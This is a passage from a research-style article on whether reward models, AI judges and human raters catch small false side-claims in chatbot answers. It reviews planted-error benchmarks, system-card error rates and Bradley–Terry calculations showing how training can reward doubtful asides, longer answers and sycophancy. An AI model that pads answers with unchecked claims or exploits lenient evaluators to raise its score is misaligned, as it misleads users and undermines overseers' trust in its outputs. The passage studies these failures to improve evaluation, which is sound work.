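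Four AI judges showed no comparable penalty for mismatches, but they did react when Hou and colleagues edited the reference lists. The researchers left the text of each answer unchanged and either gave its references wrong years or shuffled the words in their titles. Preference for the edited answer fell by between 5.9 and 20.1 points, depending on the judge and the edit. A wrong year in a reference is a very peripheral error, so this is some evidence that AI judges penalise small errors. However, it is unclear whether the judges recognised the years as false. Random past years lowered preference more than future years, which are obviously impossible, perhaps because the past years made the sources look old.

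### Missed, forgiven or disbelieved

A vote, like a single overall score, can't show whether someone missed an error or forgave it, and collecting more votes doesn't help. If the blue-sky answer with the wrong prize wins 600 of 1,000 votes, perhaps none of the voters knew which prize Rayleigh won, or perhaps all of them knew and 600 enjoyed the aside anyway. Any coefficient calculated from the votes would be the same in both cases. SciArena invites voters to explain their choice but doesn't require it.

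A small fact-check suggests that both cases occur, as does a third in which the user rejects correct answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. That user's vote would penalise accuracy, and someone who saw only the votes might conclude that the user had missed an error.

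Unsupported citations are also an imperfect measure of false side-claims. If an answer correctly says that Rayleigh won the Physics prize but links to a page about scattering, the citation is irrelevant even though the claim is true. If it says "Chemistry" and links to a website that makes the same mistake, the citation counts as supporting even though the claim is false. A false claim with no link doesn't appear in these counts. The labels also don't distinguish main claims from side-claims, so an irrelevant citation could be attached to either the main explanation of scattering or the side-claim about the prize. A preference for supporting citations, as on SciArena, is therefore weaker evidence about false side-claims than it first appears.

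### How often chatbots make such errors

Developers publish some error rates in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany new models. The most useful figures for side-claims are in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. It shows the share of claims that were wrong, the share of responses with at least one major error, and the number of correct claims per response. The first and third figures can be used to estimate the number of wrong claims per response. For example, if 4.5% of claims are wrong and responses average 7.2 correct claims, they average 7.2 × 0.045 / 0.955 = 0.34 wrong claims.

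| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

One hundred GPT-5 Thinking responses would contain about 34 wrong claims, but only about five of the responses would contain a major error. Most of the wrong claims were therefore minor, unless those five responses averaged about 3.5 or more major errors each. For the other three models, the responses with major errors would have to average about 2.5 each. A minor error isn't always in a peripheral claim, just as an error in a peripheral claim isn't always minor, as the paracetamol example shows. But many of these errors were probably the kind that evaluators are most likely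 to fail to penalise.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025) reports factual errors in GPT-5.2's answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for the errors. The card shows the results in a chart, and according to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses had a major error. At a rate of 0.8%, 100 answers with 22 claims each, like those Wanner and colleagues studied, would contain about 18 wrong claims.

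These numbers can't be compared with the August ones. Aigazine's figures for GPT-5 Thinking are 1.1% of claims, which is much lower than in August, and 7.3% of responses, which is higher. OpenAI presumably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it divides answers into claims. In its launch post for GPT-5.2, OpenAI notes that the models that look for errors can make mistakes. If they overlook errors in asides, as human readers do, the true rates are higher.

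More recent cards contain less information about ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones. It counts wrong claims and responses with any error, but doesn't report major errors separately, and it states that the rates don't reflect normal traffic. The original GPT-5.6 card includes a simulation of ChatGPT traffic, in which OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low. But the monitor used to detect fabrications judged the model's written reasoning, which might reveal that the model had invented a figure but would rarely reveal an ordinary mistake about a prize.

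OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported error. But users can report only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains few errors like the wrong Nobel Prize.

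## Planted-error tests of reward models and AI judges

Researchers can test whether an evaluator penalises an error by making one claim in a good answer false and leaving the rest unchanged. If "Physics" becomes "Chemistry" and a classifier reward model gives the answer a lower score, that change must have caused the drop. Neither public votes nor Wu and Aji's experiment can isolate the effect of an error this cleanly.

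The evaluator can either score the two versions separately or see them side by side and choose one. The method makes no difference for a classifier, because it scores each answer on its own and picks the one with the higher score. An AI judge has an advantage when it sees both versions at once, because they are nearly identical and it can tell which claim to check from where they differ.

Researchers usually report how often the original answer scores higher than the copy with the planted error, which is a poor measure of the penalty's size. A reward model passes this test whether it lowers the score by 0.001 points or a full point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.001 means raters would choose the original barely more than 50% of the time, while a gap of 1 means 73%.

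A lower score is also weak evidence that an evaluator detected an error if the evaluator marks down any edited text. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI judges, therefore combines edits that should change the verdict with edits that shouldn't. If a judge reacts to both kinds, it is responding to the editing rather than the error. The harmless edits include paraphrases, formatting changes, and longer or shorter versions with the same facts.

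### Altered words, sentences and paragraphs

In an early test of this kind, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) started with 106 Korean answers that people had scored above 4 out of 5. The answers came from KUDGE, a collection of questions and answers for testing evaluators, which they introduced in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*. They dropped 18 answers that didn't suit the test, such as imaginary stories. An annotator then put false information into the other 88 by changing a word, rewriting a sentence, or altering an argument or comparison across a paragraph.

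Three reviewers judged whether each altered passage was true. Son and colleagues discarded 34 of the 88 answers because at least one reviewer did not recognise the altered passage as false. The remaining 54 therefore contain errors that Korean readers could identify, at least when pointed to the passage.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored the 54 answers one at a time and wrote comments. The researchers counted how often the comments identified the error:

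| Size of the alteration | Answers | Identified by GPT-4o | Identified by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 54 | 9 | 9 |

The KUDGE researchers read the judges' comments instead of comparing scores because nobody had decided how many points to deduct for each error. The results therefore show whether the judges noticed errors but not how heavily they penalised them. The judges almost never mentioned one-word changes, and changing Rayleigh's Nobel Prize from "Physics" to "Chemistry" is a change of that kind. But most of KUDGE's questions concern Korean culture, and the judges may not have known the facts. They might do better on a fact as widely documented as Rayleigh's prize.

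Son and colleagues then showed evaluators the original and the corrupted version together. Claude preferred the original in 37 of the 54 pairs (69%) and GPT-4o in 36 (67%). Two classifier reward models preferred the original less than half the time, OffsetBias-RM-8B in 23 pairs (43%) and FsfairX-RM-8B in 21 (39%). With so few pairs, random choice would produce a result as low as FsfairX's about 7% of the time, so the classifiers may not have actually preferred the false versions, but they did not reliably prefer the true ones.

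FsfairX was the best evaluator in the study on ordinary pairs of Korean answers, agreeing with human ratings 90% of the time. The two answers in each pair come from different chatbots and differ in many ways, so an evaluator can pick the better one without checking any particular fact. A high score on ordinary pairs is therefore poor evidence that a reward model will detect a false detail such as a wrong prize.

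Seeing both versions helped the AI judges find the error. GPT-4o identified it in 26 cases and Claude in 32, up from nine each when they saw a single answer. They also invented reasons for their choice, GPT-4o in 13 cases and Claude in 16. GPT-4o chose the original 36 times but identified the error only 26 times, so at least ten of its correct choices were not based on the error. Son and colleagues add that evaluators rarely see two nearly identical answers in practice. The figures for single answers are therefore probably a better guide to how a judge scores a chatbot's answers during training.

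### Errors placed throughout long answers

KUDGE varied the size of the error. Huang and colleagues included a "needle-in-a-haystack" test in their benchmark for long answers, which kept the error roughly the same size and varied its position and the length of the answer. The name comes from tests in which a language model has to find one fact in a long document.

Huang and colleagues picked 100 requests from their benchmark, leaving out mathematical reasoning because an inserted error would break the logic of a solution. For each request, Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, or very roughly 750 to 6,000 words. GPT-4o read the text around a chosen point in each answer and wrote a false statement to fit there. The researchers inserted the false statement in one copy of the answer and a similar but true statement at the same point in another copy. An evaluator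 passed if it preferred the copy with the true statement. The researchers ran the same test with harmful phrases instead of false statements, and the two tests had 7,200 pairs in total.

The true statement controls for awkwardness. Adding a sentence to finished text can make it read badly, and an evaluator might mark the answer down for that. Both copies have an added sentence, so any awkwardness should affect their scores about equally.

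Most of the false statements are also peripheral, although Huang and colleagues don't describe them that way, because each answer was complete before the false sentence was inserted. A sentence that contradicted the main claim would be an exception. The test is therefore unusually close to a direct test of false side-claims.

The number of insertions rose with length, at one per 1,000 tokens, which Huang and colleagues say keeps the density of inserted material constant. However, the total number of pairs suggests that each pair contained only one error. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has one insertion point, an answer of 2,000 has two, and so on up to eight, then 100 requests give 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 3,600 points. Two kinds of content make 7,200, exactly the number of pairs. An 8,000-token answer would then have supplied eight pairs, each with the error in a different place. If so, a long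 answer has the same single error among a much larger amount of correct text, which makes it less surprising that a judge finds it less often.

GPT-4o's accuracy was fairly high at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally fell after that. It was weaker on errors in the middle, a pattern other researchers had already found when language models read long documents. The classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was less sensitive to length. It did best on errors near the end, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its training explains this. Each training text starts with the user's request, which is the same for both answers in a pair, so any differences come later.

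Both evaluators would find an error in an aside about Rayleigh easier to catch in the last sentence than in the middle of a 5,000-word report. Ordinary chat answers are much shorter than any in this test (roughly 400 tokens in NVIDIA's preference data), so the effect of length matters mainly for research reports and similar documents. Huang and colleagues tested only two evaluators, both from 2024, and newer judges may have a different weak spot.

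Some of the weakness on long answers may come from training. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues sorted 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each group. The classifiers did about equally well whichever group they had trained on, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer answers.

Whole-number scores also make it harder for a judge to penalise small errors. On the main part of the benchmark, which has no planted errors, evaluators had to rank one good answer above three worse ones. GPT-4.1 succeeded 74.6% of the time when it chose among the answers but only 53.1% when it scored them separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. The judges often gave different answers the same score, and Huang and colleagues counted a tie as a failure. Malik and colleagues also found that AI judges often gave tied scores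 when asked for ratings from 1 to 10. A judge could detect that Rayleigh's prize was in Physics but still give both versions an 8, because it treated the mistake as too small to deduct a full point.

### Errors that models make unprompted

A planted error may be easier to catch than one a chatbot makes by itself. The factuality section of *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, contains both kinds of error. It has 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Nine language models answered them, sometimes normally and sometimes under instructions to make subtle factual mistakes. For each question, the evaluator must pick the one accurate answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

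Malik and colleagues found that reward models did worse when all the inaccurate answers came from models answering normally than when some or all of the errors were deliberately induced. They conclude that reward models are good at picking up induced errors. They don't establish why, but it may be because natural errors are more likely to be plausible to a language model, and the evaluator is usually a language model too. In one of their examples of an induced error, a model asked how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket invented a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which few chatbots would write by accident.

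If this holds generally, planted-error tests make evaluators look better than they are. It would also affect Huang and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o wrote the false statements and was also one of the two evaluators, because it could presumably identify most of its own statements as false. Malik and colleagues' final set mixes deliberate and natural errors, with slightly more deliberate ones, because using only natural errors would have left too few questions.

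In their 2025 results, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a language model that Contextual AI trained as a judge, had the highest factuality score, 87.2%. The best classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.6%. General models prompted to judge scored lower: Claude Opus 4 got 82.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4%.

These percentages are lower than they would be in a test with two answers, because the accurate answer has to beat three others. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that won each one 95.5% of the time would pick the accurate answer about 87% of the time (0.955³). Real comparisons aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the best evaluators were quite good at recognising inaccurate answers, and much better than the classifiers were on KUDGE. However, an inaccurate answer in *RewardBench 2* can contain several errors, and it also differs from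 the accurate one in wording and content.

Training data made a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained their own classifiers on two public collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork. Starting from the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the best classifier trained on Tulu scored 75.4% on factuality, and the best trained on Skywork scored 62.5%. Training on Skywork produced much better scores on staying on topic (92.3% against 76.2%). A developer who chose between the two by that score would get a reward model that is worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

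Malik and colleagues' labelling method limits what can be learned from the scores about side-claims. GPT-4o first sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the accurate answer from each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. An error that both models overlooked would have stayed in an "accurate" answer, so the test is likely to leave out the errors that are hardest for AI judges to detect. The labels also don't record whether an error affected the main claim.

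### Judging long answers against a reference

Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *LFQA-E*, also used naturally occurring faults, but had people with relevant training decide which answer was better. They took 1,618 questions from a Reddit forum and Chinese exam papers, and paired answers of similar quality by people and chatbots. Experts checked a reference answer for each question. The evaluator saw this reference and could choose either answer or call a tie.

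People with doctorates agreed with the recorded choice 79.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5, 57.5% for GPT-4o, 54.0% for the Skywork classifier from the needle test, and 52.2% for another Skywork classifier. Classifiers are at a disadvantage because their scores almost never tie, but excluding the pairs that people had called ties raised their agreement only to 57.6% and 55.4%, where chance is 50%. The AI judges could call ties but rarely did so when people had. GPT-4o recognised the most, with only 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones.

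Fan and colleagues read the judges' explanations to find out what had gone wrong. For the two models they analysed in detail, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, most mistakes fell into two groups. Either the judge failed to identify the key points in an answer, or it didn't discount irrelevant or incorrect details. The second group combines true padding with false statements, and it's not clear how many of each there were, so it isn't direct evidence about false side-claims.

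Catching a false side-claim usually wouldn't raise a judge's score on the benchmark either. The annotators listed the key information in the reference and checked which answer contained more of it, so correcting Rayleigh's prize would probably not have changed their verdict, as under the reference-match rules described earlier. A judge that preferred the answer with the right prize could then be marked wrong. The low scores therefore show that judges often disagree with careful readers about long answers, but not that judges are too lenient towards false side-claims.

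In one failed case, the question was how police track down a fugitive. GPT-4o criticised the better answer for mentioning credit cards, saying the reference called tracking them ineffective, but the reference doesn't mention credit cards.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can also invent a reason and still choose the right answer, as GPT-4o and Claude sometimes did on KUDGE. Counting correct choices doesn't detect this, but two studies from 2026 also evaluate the judges' reasons.

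Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, started from the explanations that NVIDIA's raters had written for their choices in the HelpSteer3 data. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. A judge then had to list its five main reasons before giving a verdict, and another language model matched those reasons to the raters' points. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't count several times. The researchers call the result rationale consistency:

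rationale consistency = average over all pairs of (points matched / points the rater made)

Of 19 recent language models, even the best scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The raters preferred the second answer, partly because the first left out the product's name and broke the limit. Both models also chose the second answer, but while o3 gave three of the raters' four reasons, o3-mini gave none and instead praised the emojis and the answer's description of itself as "Under 100 Characters".

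A judge can therefore prefer an answer with a correct side-claim, such as the right prize, without having checked that claim. If o3-mini preferred the answer with "Physics" to the one with "Chemistry" because it had better headings, it might make the opposite choice when the headings changed.

Wang and colleagues found that training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. They therefore multiplied the verdict reward (1 if correct, 0 if not) by a score for the reasons. This raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37% and improved the verdicts by 3 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 on another.

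However, training a judge to match the raters' reasons doesn't help it catch errors that the raters missed, and can discourage it from reporting them. The score for reasons is average precision, which is highest when the matching reasons come first. Suppose a rater gave two reasons and never looked up Rayleigh's prize. A judge that lists only those two reasons scores 1. If it lists the prize error first and the rater's reasons second and third, it scores (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. If it lists the prize error last, it scores 1 again. A judge trained on this score would learn to mention such errors last, or not at all.

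Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid this problem by not using the raters' reasons. They point out that an explanation can differ from a rater's and still be valid. Their method, DeCert, scores an explanation by having AI models check whether its claims are supported, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether the verdict follows from what it says.

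DeCert can give credit for spotting the wrong prize, but probably not much. A language model lists the important issues in a comparison and gives each a weight. The coverage score is the share of the total weight that the explanation addresses. For example, with invented weights of 1 for clarity, 0.9 for completeness and 0.1 for the prize, an explanation that leaves out the prize still gets 95% for coverage. The overall score is the cube root of the product of coverage and two other scores, so if those two are perfect, leaving out the prize lowers the overall score only from 1 to about 0.98.

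Sun and colleagues then trained judges to prefer well-supported explanations, including when every sampled verdict was already correct. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised one judge's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on one benchmark and from 48.3% to 52.0% on another. The trained judges also depended less on which answer came first. The share of pairs they judged correctly in both orders was up to 14.8 percentage points higher than for the untrained models. Swapping the order is also an easy check for planted-error tests, because a judge that always picks the first answer will pick the true version half the time.

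Neither study planted any errors, so they don't establish whether a judge with better reasons catches more false side-claims.

### Giving the judge something to check against

A judge that works from memory can miss an error because it lacks the relevant fact. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested what information helps a judge find errors. Giving the judge the material used to generate the answer raised recall, the share of errors it found, by 0.322. A reference answer alone didn't help. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on faulty and sound cases, was 0.552 with the reference answer and 0.565 with no added material, where guessing scores 0.5.

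Giving the judge a plausible but unrelated document of the same length raised its false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Telling it what requirements the answer had to meet reduced false alarms by 3.59 per answer. In training, false alarms penalise true side-claims, which could teach a chatbot to leave out asides altogether.

When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no source document to give the judge, so the judge would have to find its own evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that first tries to decide without searching. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. In tests on factual questions, searching let the judge decide many more cases itself while keeping its error rate under control.

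Those tests checked whether an answer to a factual question was correct, which is the main claim. The same procedure might not work on a long answer with a false aside. A judge could be certain that the explanation of scattering is right and approve the answer without running a search on the aside about Rayleigh. To catch the error, it would need to assess its certainty about each claim separately. Neither paper plants a false side-claim and runs the same judge with and without web search, which would be the most direct test of whether search helps.

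### Size, position and centrality

An error's size, position and centrality are easy to confuse. Writing "Chemistry" instead of "Physics" is a one-word error about a peripheral matter. Writing that air scatters red light more strongly than blue also takes only a word or two, but it makes the main claim false. An invented paragraph about Rayleigh's childhood would be a large error but still peripheral. Any of these errors could appear anywhere in the answer.

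The differences KUDGE found between error sizes could therefore partly reflect how central the errors were to the answer. Its paragraph-sized errors changed arguments and comparisons, which are more likely than a single word to be part of the main answer. Son and colleagues think the judges noticed these errors because they changed the overall context.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) corrupted answers by increasing amounts and checked whether their scores fell accordingly. AI judges generally tracked the corruption less well than the other methods tested, even though they had a reference answer. For one small judge, Gemma 3 4B, the correlations between corruption and score were −0.63 and −0.79, where −1 would be perfect. A judge can do well on this kind of test by scoring answers with many errors below answers with few, and still miss a single false detail, such as a wrong prize.

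In other tests, the method for choosing which claim to change affects how central that claim is. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple software that works in any language. It finds numbers by their digits and changes them at random, so it can alter the year of Rayleigh's prize as easily as a figure in the main explanation. It also removes names, and in a separate test pads answers with repeated sentences to see whether the judge rewards length. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes only values on which the answer to the question depends, so it doesn't test side-claims at all. It changes these values in the source documents, not in the answer, so the judge reads the same answer in both conditions and the answer's style can't affect the result.

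| Test | What the researchers varied | Centrality of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| KUDGE | Size: word, sentence or paragraph | Not recorded |
| Needle test in Long-form RewardBench | Position of the error, length of the answer | Mostly peripheral |
| *RewardBench 2*, factuality | Natural or deliberate errors | Mixed |
| *BabelJudge* | Kind of damage, such as wrong numbers or missing names | Mixed |
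| *Eval-Pair Matrix* | Whether the sources support the answer | Always central |

None of these tests varies how central an error is to the answer while keeping its size and position the same. A later section describes a test that falsifies an answer's key claims to check whether claim-level metrics change.

One way to isolate centrality would be to keep the answer fixed and change the question. Take a paragraph that explains why the sky is blue and says which Nobel Prize Rayleigh won. It can serve as an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" or to "Which Nobel Prize did Rayleigh win?" An evaluator would score the "Physics" and "Chemistry" versions under each question, and the researchers would compare the two drops:

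effect of centrality = (drop when the question is about the prize) − (drop when the question is about the sky)

The false word and its position are the same in both cases. If the score fell by 2 points under the question about the prize and by 0.1 under the question about the sky, the evaluator evidently had the knowledge to detect the error. Because the question about the prize also directs attention to the error, the evaluator may have missed it under the question about the sky, or noticed it and given it little weight. Researchers could then ask an AI judge to list the false claims in the answer about the sky. If the list included "Chemistry", a lack of knowledge could not explain the small penalty, though the judge might have found the error only because it was asked to look.

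## What happens to a small error when the whole answer gets one score

A reward model trained on people's choices can learn to penalise a false side-claim even if most raters miss it. The penalty will be much smaller than the one careful raters would apply, and the Bradley–Terry formula shows how much smaller.

Suppose raters compare two copies of the blue-sky answer that differ only in Rayleigh's prize, "Physics" in one and "Chemistry" in the other. One rater in ten notices the mistake, and those who notice choose the clean copy 95% of the time. The rest see two equally good answers and choose at random. The clean copy's share of wins is:

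0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.545

Trained on enough of these choices, the reward model learns a gap between the two scores equal to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Here the gap is ln(0.545/0.455), or about 0.18. If every rater had noticed the error, it would be ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. So when only a tenth of raters notice, the penalty is about a sixteenth of what it would be if they all did.

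| Raters who notice | Clean answer wins | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 59.0% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 86.0% | 1.82 |
| 100% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

Even when half the raters notice, the penalty is only a third of its full size.

### When careful raters are a minority

Whether a rater noticed the error affects the choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by their average chance of beating the other answers, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This rule gives less weight to strong preferences than averaging the raters' own scores would. In the Rayleigh example, the raters' average penalty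 is 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29, but the model learns a penalty of 0.18.

The difference matters more when the other raters like the answer with the error. Suppose one answer about paracetamol includes the dangerous dose and another leaves it out. A tenth of raters recognise the danger and choose the safe answer 95% of the time. The rest like the extra detail and choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The safe answer wins only 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 45.5% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the dangerous one higher. Even if the careful raters always chose the safe answer, it would win only 46%, because a vote counts the same whether the rater thinks the dose could kill someone or slightly prefers more detail.

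Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, even though the few students who need them lose a lot by it.

Raters who are equally unreliable about everything are less of a problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates such raters. Doubling their randomness halves every difference in reward, so their accuracy on a pair they used to label correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. Raters who miss factual errors but notice an answer's length and detail shrink only the penalty for errors, and the reward for detail keeps its full size.

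### When adding an uncertain claim pays

A chatbot that isn't sure of a detail can include it or leave it out. Let v be the reward for the extra detail, c the cost of an error that the evaluator notices, q the chance that it notices, and p the chance that the claim is true. Including the claim changes the expected reward by v − (1 − p)qc, so it pays when:

v > (1 − p)qc, or equivalently p > 1 − v/(qc)

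With v = 0.1 and c = 1, if the evaluator notices every error, adding the claim raises the score on average only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be true. If the evaluator notices one error in five, the threshold drops to 50%. At one in ten, it drops to zero, so even a claim that is certainly false doesn't lower the score on average. Training will favour doubtful details if they raise the score on average, even if the chatbot never does this calculation.

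A reward model's penalty is fixed after training, so qc is best read as the average deduction for a false claim. With the table's penalties instead, and v still at 0.1, the claim has to be 97% likely to be true if all the raters noticed such errors, and 45% likely if a tenth of them did.

Missed errors also weaken the incentive to get details right. If a chatbot learns to make its asides true 90% of the time instead of 50%, it gains 0.4 per aside when the evaluator detects every error, but only 0.08 when it detects a fifth of them. False alarms weaken the incentive further. If the evaluator is as likely to mark down a true aside as a false one, the chance that an aside is true has no effect on the expected score.

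These small gains add up over a long answer. Ten asides that are each 80% likely to be true contain two false claims on average. With v = 0.1, c = 1 and q = 0.2, each aside adds 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the expected score, so the ten together add 0.6. This assumes the effects are additive, but a rater who catches one mistake may start to distrust the rest of the answer, and each noticed error would then lower the score by more than c.

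Wu and Aji's crowd ratings allow a rough comparison between the penalty for an error and the gain from length. One minor error lowered an answer's rating by 17 Elo points (0.10 in log-odds), while about 50 extra words raised it by 121 points (0.70). At face value, adding the words would raise the rating even if they were certain to contain a minor error. The ratings for worse answers fit this. By these figures, a 100-word answer with about three minor errors should beat a correct 50-word answer 59% of the time with crowd workers. With experts the two should roughly tie, and if the three errors are major, the short answer should win 69% of the time.

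This is an illustration, not an estimate for current systems. The 17-point gap could easily be chance, and the extra 50 words probably included useful advice as well as asides, so 0.70 is too high for a side-claim alone. Developers' raters and scoring methods have also changed since 2023. The threshold assumes that a false aside earns the same reward for detail as a true one, and that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly.

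There is better evidence that v is often above zero. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes chatbots learning to write longer answers because these reliably score higher, even when they are no more accurate or helpful. Models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, develop the same habit, so fixing the reward model alone may not remove it.

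### How training can increase errors that it penalises

Training can make false side-claims more common even when the reward model deducts points for each one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for when this happens. They assume that training perfectly optimises the usual objective, which includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then weights each answer's starting probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. An unwanted trait becomes more common exactly when answers with the trait have a higher average exp(βr) than answers without it.

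The comparison group for a false aside includes all the answers with no aside. In the earlier example, the plain blue-sky explanation scored 1.0, the version with the wrong prize 1.5 and the version with the right one 1.8. If the chatbot writes these 50%, 20% and 30% of the time before training, then training with β = 3 raises the right version to 70% and leaves the wrong one almost unchanged at 19%. So even a modest penalty helps somewhat if training can teach the chatbot the correct prize.

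For an obscure fact that never comes up in training, the chatbot may learn only to add asides. If 40% of its asides are still wrong, answers with an aside score 1.68 on average. Training then raises the share of answers with an aside from 50% to 88%, and the share with a false aside from 20% to 35%.

Shapira and colleagues tested the principle on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They didn't test false side-claims, which are harder to study this way because researchers have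 to measure the reward for detail and the penalty for error separately.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

The best-known argument that scoring encourages false claims concerns short questions with one right answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot asked for a birthday it has no record of. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guessed date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance.

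Kalai, Nachum and colleagues develop this argument formally in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, has AI judges grade answers to real chats out of 10. Judges are told to give 5 or 6 to "fair" answers with factual errors and 3 or 4 to answers that don't meaningfully help, so a model could still score better by making something up than by saying "I don't know".

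They also compared two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most of the questions it didn't get right.

They propose taking off points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0, guessing scores better on average than declining when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). The threshold for side-claims has the same form, with L = (qc − v)/v. In the earlier example, L is 9 if the evaluator notices every error and 1 if it notices a fifth of them. A developer could therefore set a strict penalty that is lenient in practice because the evaluator misses most errors.

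To test the remedy, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if their two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with one point off per error its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the models did better with the double check at every penalty tested. (When there was no penalty, they used it to pick the better answer and never declined.)

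Their theory also suggests which details a chatbot is likely to get wrong. In a simplified setting, after a model's initial training on text, its rate of false claims about arbitrary facts is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. Rayleigh's prize appears in many places, so most chatbots should know it. The date of one of his minor lectures might appear once or not at all, and an aside is a natural place for such a detail.

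But the argument leaves out several ways in which long answers differ from short ones. The Nature paper sets aside answers with multiple claims and treats each response as correct, wrong or a refusal to answer. The earlier preprint, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, suggests counting a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but adds that it would be natural to consider how many it contains. It also acknowledges that errors vary in size and that a model can express uncertainty by omitting a detail.

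A chatbot that declines to answer a question about someone's birthday gets no credit, but one that explains why the sky is blue without mentioning Rayleigh's prize still gets full credit. If the grader fails any answer that contains a falsehood and gives nothing for extra detail, an uncertain aside can only lower the expected score. If the grader checks only the main claim, the aside makes no difference. All-or-nothing grading therefore encourages guesses about birthdays but doesn't by itself encourage guesses in asides. To encourage those, the grader must also reward detail and miss or excuse enough of the errors.

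### Noisy labels and length

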